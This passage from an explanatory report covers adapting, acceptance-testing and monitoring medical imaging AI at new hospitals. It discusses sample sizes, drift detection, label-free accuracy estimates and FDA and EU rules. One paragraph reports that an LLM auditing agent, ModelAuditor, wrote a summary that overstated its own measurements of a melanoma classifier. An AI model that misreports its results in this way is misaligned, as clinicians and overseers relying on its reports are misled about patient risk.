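$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \frac{q - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

This formula uses the sensitivity and specificity from the old site, so it fails in the same circumstances. In the example, both are 0.84 at a cutoff of 1. With the new scanner and a true prevalence of 2%, the model flags 32% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 24%. Correcting the probabilities with that figure would make them worse than leaving them uncorrected.

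### Choosing a method

The hospital should first list which of the disease rate, patients, machines and labelling rules differ from those at the original site. If the labelling rules differ, it has to settle which are right before adapting the model. It should then try to label about 100 local patients, half of them with the disease, and run the unchanged model on them. If the AUROC is around 0.85, its standard error will be about 0.04, so the test can detect a drop of 0.10 but not 0.03.

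| Local labels | The scores have shifted but the ranking holds | The ranking is worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct the odds, if only the disease rate differs | Recompute batch statistics for each scanner separately |
| About 100 patients | Reset the cutoff, then fit $a$ and $b$ | Retrain the last layer, try fine-tuning the whole network, and keep whichever does better in cross-validation |
| Several hundred, covering every disease | The same, for each scanner separately | Fine-tune the whole network, and set aside a third of the patients for the final test |

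Without labels, the hospital cannot tell which column applies, but it can at least compare the share of patients the model flags with the share expected from local records. If the two shares are far apart, as at hospital 5, entropy minimisation and self-training are likely to make the model worse.

The more harm an error could do, the more evidence a laboratory or hospital needs before using an adapted model. A laboratory that sorts cell images for a follow-up experiment can try an adaptation method that needs no labels and check a sample of the results by eye. If a wrong answer could delay treatment for cancer, the hospital should freeze the model's weights and test that exact version on labelled data from local patients whose data was not used in the adaptation. If it cannot get those labels, it should not use the adapted model for that purpose.

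## Approving a model for a site and monitoring it

Once a hospital has chosen a model and made any local adjustments, it has to decide whether that exact version is good enough to use, and then find out promptly if its performance drops.

### A local acceptance test

Holding out one site at a time estimates how a model will do at a typical new hospital. An acceptance test measures how it does at this one:

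1. Freeze the model, the threshold and the image processing, and record all the version numbers.
2. Write down the result that counts as a pass.
3. Run the model on consecutive patients without showing its output to the staff who treat them. A hand-picked sample tends to contain too many clear cases.
4. Have experts settle the correct answers without seeing the model's output.
5. Report sensitivity and specificity for each instrument, and the share of patients the model could not process.

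The share of cases that go unanalysed can be large. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that only 9,266 of 10,878 cases were analysed in the trial deployment of Google's breast screening system. The system cannot handle breast implants or non-standard sets of views, for example, so a clinic would still need a second human reader for those women.

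The number of diseased patients determines how precisely the test measures sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity $p$ to within $\pm w$ with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

of them. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, $n$ is 139. At a prevalence of 5%, that means testing about 2,800 consecutive patients. The same sample contains over 2,600 healthy patients, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 0.90 to within about 0.01.

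The pass criterion has to suit the sample size. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.90 and the hospital tests 139 diseased patients. The model will pass about 94% of the time if the hospital requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 0.80, but only about half the time if it requires the lower end to be above 0.85.

If results are reported separately for each machine, each one needs its own 139 cases. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices. These included only 130 cancers, an average of about 43 per device, which gives a margin of error of about 0.09 for a sensitivity of 0.90. The Google study estimates that each subgroup needs 150–200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000–15,000 examinations. The examination figure looks too low, because at the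 study's own rate of 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many cancers would take roughly 20,000–26,000 examinations.

Labelling is often the most time-consuming part of testing a model at a site. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* describes a London hospital's test of software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The software had processed 5,042 scans, but the radiologists had time to review only 200, the 93 it had flagged and 107 chosen at random from the rest. To calculate figures for the full set, the researchers assumed that all the unreviewed scans were free of clots.

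That assumption can greatly inflate sensitivity. Even if none of the 107 sampled scans had contained a clot, the true rate among the 4,949 unflagged scans could be as high as 2.8%, or about 139 missed clots. If 80 of the flagged scans were correct, sensitivity could be anywhere from 37% to 100%. A hospital that reviews only a sample should weight each scan by the number it represents, so here each missed clot in the sample would count as about 46.

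A model may fail only because its threshold is wrong. Google's researchers set their system's threshold using mammograms from around 2016, then ran the system silently at two London screening services in 2023–24. They aimed to keep its recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, within two percentage points of the first human reader's. After about two weeks, they raised the threshold.

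| | AI recall, old threshold | First reader | AI recall, new threshold | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers checked the new threshold on later patients and found that it met the target at the first service but still fell short at the second. The AUROC for individual breasts did not reveal the problem, because it was 0.98 in both the earlier data and the trial.

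### What unlabelled images can reveal

Labels are expensive enough that researchers have looked for ways to predict accuracy at a new site without them. One early hope was that accuracy on familiar data would be enough. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar test sets. They rescaled both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. For many photograph and satellite datasets, the points then lay almost exactly on a line:

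$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{familiar}}) + b.$$

For example, with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$, models that are 90% and 95% accurate on familiar data would be 81.5% and 87.5% accurate on the new data. Both models lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

The pattern did not hold on the lymph-node images of Camelyon17. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the unseen hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread, and strong augmentation only reduced it. Miller and colleagues derive the line for a shift that scales the variation in the data equally in all directions, which suggests a possible reason. A new stain may alter some features much more than others, so two networks that are equally accurate at the training hospitals can differ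 greatly at a new one if they depend on different features. Even where the line holds, fitting $a$ and $b$ requires some labelled images from the new site.

A second approach estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. The difference-of-confidences method assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. If a model is 90% accurate at its home site, and its average confidence falls from 93% there to 86% at the new site, the estimated accuracy at the new site is 83%. In this example, average thresholded confidence would instead find the confidence level that 90% of the home images exceed, and estimate accuracy as the share of new images that exceed it.

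Both methods fail when a model is confidently wrong. In the earlier brightness example, the second scanner shifts tumour nuclei to the wrong side of the cutoff, as far from it as before, and moves normal nuclei further from the cutoff on the correct side. Average confidence therefore rises, although the model now misses every tumour.

The estimates can be poor even on everyday photographs. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested how well such methods estimate sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct). On one set of artificially altered photographs, average thresholded confidence was off by a mean of 17.1 percentage points. Using a separate threshold for each class halved the error to 8.5 points, which is still too much to tell a sensitivity of 0.90 from one of 0.82.

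In medical imaging, how useful these signals are depends on which kind of harm the hospital wants to predict. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and tried to predict the harm to two public classifiers from signals that need no labels. The change in the average predicted probabilities was the best signal for predicting harm to the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Its error was less than half that of a baseline that always predicted the average harm from other kinds of alteration. But when the same signal was used to predict the loss of AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks patients, its error was 63% larger than the baseline's.

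Simulating the new scanner may work better. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) used a generative model to redraw labelled chest X-rays as if they came from another scanner or another group of patients. The change in performance on these images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional alteration, a change of sharpness. The rank correlation was much lower, at 0.49, so the 0.93 may come largely from separating big drops between scanners from small ones between patient groups. A generative model also cannot simulate a scanner unless it has been trained on images from that scanner.

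### An auditing agent

Someone still has to decide which changes to simulate. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, a system that uses a large language model to make this choice. The user supplies a trained image classifier and a sample of labelled images, and answers questions about where the classifier will be used. Two copies of the language model then debate which performance measures and image changes to test. Software runs hundreds of tests, and ModelAuditor writes a report with suggestions for retraining. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs less than $0.50.

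The researchers first audited a well-known melanoma classifier, which they described as intended for smartphone photographs from rural clinics. Modest changes in brightness lowered its sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. According to the agent's summary, the classifier would miss every third melanoma in typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half, so the agent's summary needs to be checked against its measurements. The classifier's AUROC fell by more than 15% on an outside collection with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions, as the audit had suggested, though other differences may have contributed.

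On Camelyon17, four networks lost an average of 7% of their AUROC at the held-out hospital. Retraining with the agent's suggested augmentations recovered up to 15% of this loss, more than a standard automatic augmentation method did. Across the study's three medical tasks, the recovery was 15–25%. Newer language models would probably choose better tests, but the tests would still cover only changes that the software can simulate. An audit of this kind can find weaknesses before the acceptance test but cannot replace it.

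### Monitoring after approval

Passing the acceptance test shows that the model worked with the machines and patients at the time of the test. Several checks can detect later changes, some sooner than others.

| Check | Typical delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions and settings in image headers | none | changes that the header does not record |
| The same reference specimen, imaged regularly | days to weeks | changes in patients or specimen preparation |
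| Share of patients the model flags | weeks | errors that cancel out |
| Statistical test on images or embeddings | days to months | changes in labelling rules |
| Comparison with later diagnoses | months to years | patients nobody followed up |

Header checks are easy to run and would have caught one of the clearest documented failures. Researchers ran a commercial breast screening system on several years of archived mammograms from a Scottish programme. With the threshold held fixed, the system would have recalled 8–13% of women each month before a software update to the mammography machines and 24–39% after it, while the human readers' accuracy hardly changed. Four machines received the update on different dates, and the recall rate rose on each after its own update, which makes another cause unlikely.

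A new machine can have a similar effect. In the archived mammograms of the Google study, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Such changes are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined the headers of images from 498 British machines and found that processing versions, settings and dose differed between machines, and that software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure the effect on any AI system.

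A reference specimen separates changes in the instrument from changes in the patients. A pathology laboratory can scan the same glass slide every week and run the model on it. Since the tissue is the same, a change in the score beyond the usual rescanning noise must come from the scanner, its software or the fading of the slide. Keeping a second slide in the dark helps rule out fading. A radiology department can scan a phantom, a plastic test object, and track the image's brightness, noise and resolution, though a diagnostic model's score on a phantom means little.

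Small changes are easier to detect if they accumulate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for gradual drift. Let $x_t$ be the reference slide's score in week $t$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation from a stable period. A common version is

$$S_t = \max\Bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} - 0.5\Bigr),$$

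with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 5 and a matching sum for downward drift. If the score rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the alarm takes about 10 weeks on average. A rule that waits for a single score three standard deviations from the mean would take about 44 weeks.

For patients' images, a common check is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of images could plausibly come from the same distribution. One such test computes features $\varphi$ of each image's embedding and measures the distance between the averages of the old set $X$ and the new set $Y$:

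$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bigl\lVert \overline{\varphi(X)} - \overline{\varphi(Y)} \bigr\rVert^2.$$

Software then shuffles the images between the two sets, perhaps 999 times, and counts how often the distance between the shuffled sets is at least as large as the original distance. It raises an alarm if this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles. With this limit, a daily test would give about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changed, so a hospital that tests often needs a stricter one.

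In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) applied such tests to 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived, and tracked the performance of a classifier for 14 findings. A test that combined the images with the classifier's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, while the average AUROC stayed fairly stable. An alarm would therefore have reflected a real change in the patients, but not a decline in the classifier's performance on its original task. The average can hide a decline in a single finding, though, and Kore and colleagues found that scores for single findings were more sensitive to change.

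The tests needed many images. In one experiment, the researchers raised the proportion of men. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected an increase of 40%, but with 500 images it detected none of the increases they tried. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

### Harmless alarms and silent failures

Badea and colleagues showed exactly how an alarm can be harmless. A classifier's last layer computes its scores from the embedding $h$ as $Wh + b$. If a change $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then

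$$W(h+\delta) + b = Wh + b,$$

so the predictions stay the same however large $\delta$ is. For example, if the score is $h_1 - h_2$, adding 3 to both numbers moves the embedding a long way without affecting the score. The researchers made six changes of this kind to the embeddings of their two classifiers. A monitor that watched the embeddings raised an alarm all six times, while one that watched the scores raised none.

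The reverse also happened in two further networks, where the researchers shifted the embeddings just enough to add a fixed amount to every score. The four larger shifts made the Brier score worse. The score monitor detected all four, but the embedding monitor detected none. In the simple example, adding 0.5 to $h_1$ alone moves the embedding much less than adding 3 to both numbers, yet it changes the score.

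These changes to embeddings were artificial, but the gap between monitors also appeared with altered images. For the first two classifiers, the embedding monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the score monitor 52%. Typically, about 87% of the movement in the embeddings was in directions that don't affect the last layer's output. Both classifiers had AUROCs below the researchers' minimum of 0.75, but the other two networks met their standard and gave similar results. A hospital should therefore monitor the outputs as well as the images, and treat an alarm from the images alone as a reason to look for a cause and label some recent cases.

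Performance can also fall when neither the images nor the outputs change, for example if a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease. The hospital can detect this only from labels, which may arrive slowly. It needs about 70 diseased patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The London trial found 73 cancers at 12 sites in about two months, so a single site might need two years to find that many. A site would need only about 200 women to detect a rise in the share flagged from 6.3% to 10.9%, and a site in the trial sees that many in two or three weeks. Detection might take longer in practice, because the recall rate varied considerably from week to week.

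Radiology reports provide faster labels. The American College of Radiology (2026) runs a registry called Assess-AI, which uses a language model to extract findings from reports and compares them with the AI's output. Hospitals can then investigate disagreements and compare their results with national figures. Agreement with a report is weaker evidence than agreement with a biopsy, since the radiologist may have seen the AI's output before writing the report, and both may have missed the same disease.

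### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises diagnostic software as a medical device. A significant change normally requires a new application, which could discourage a manufacturer from updating a model for a new scanner. A manufacturer with an authorised predetermined change control plan can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. A plan might, for example, allow a new threshold for each scanner model after a test on a set number of patients. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

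The guidance is not binding, although Kuhn and Buettner describe it as mandating systematic audits. It is addressed to manufacturers, so it does not give hospitals permission to alter a product. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends local calibration only where the product supports it and the law allows it. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect drift, but this request does not create a duty to monitor.

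The American College of Radiology gives hospitals more detailed advice in its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which it approved in 2026. It advises them to keep an inventory of their AI tools and versions, run local acceptance tests, monitor for drift and decide in advance when to stop using a tool.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is the case for most diagnostic imaging software. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their life. Manufacturers must state the accuracy in the instructions and monitor their products after sale. Hospitals must monitor the system in use, and if they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend it and inform the manufacturer. The Act sets no numerical limit on how far performance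 may fall at a new site, so a hospital needs its own criterion.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers and hospitals planning an approval should check which date is in force.
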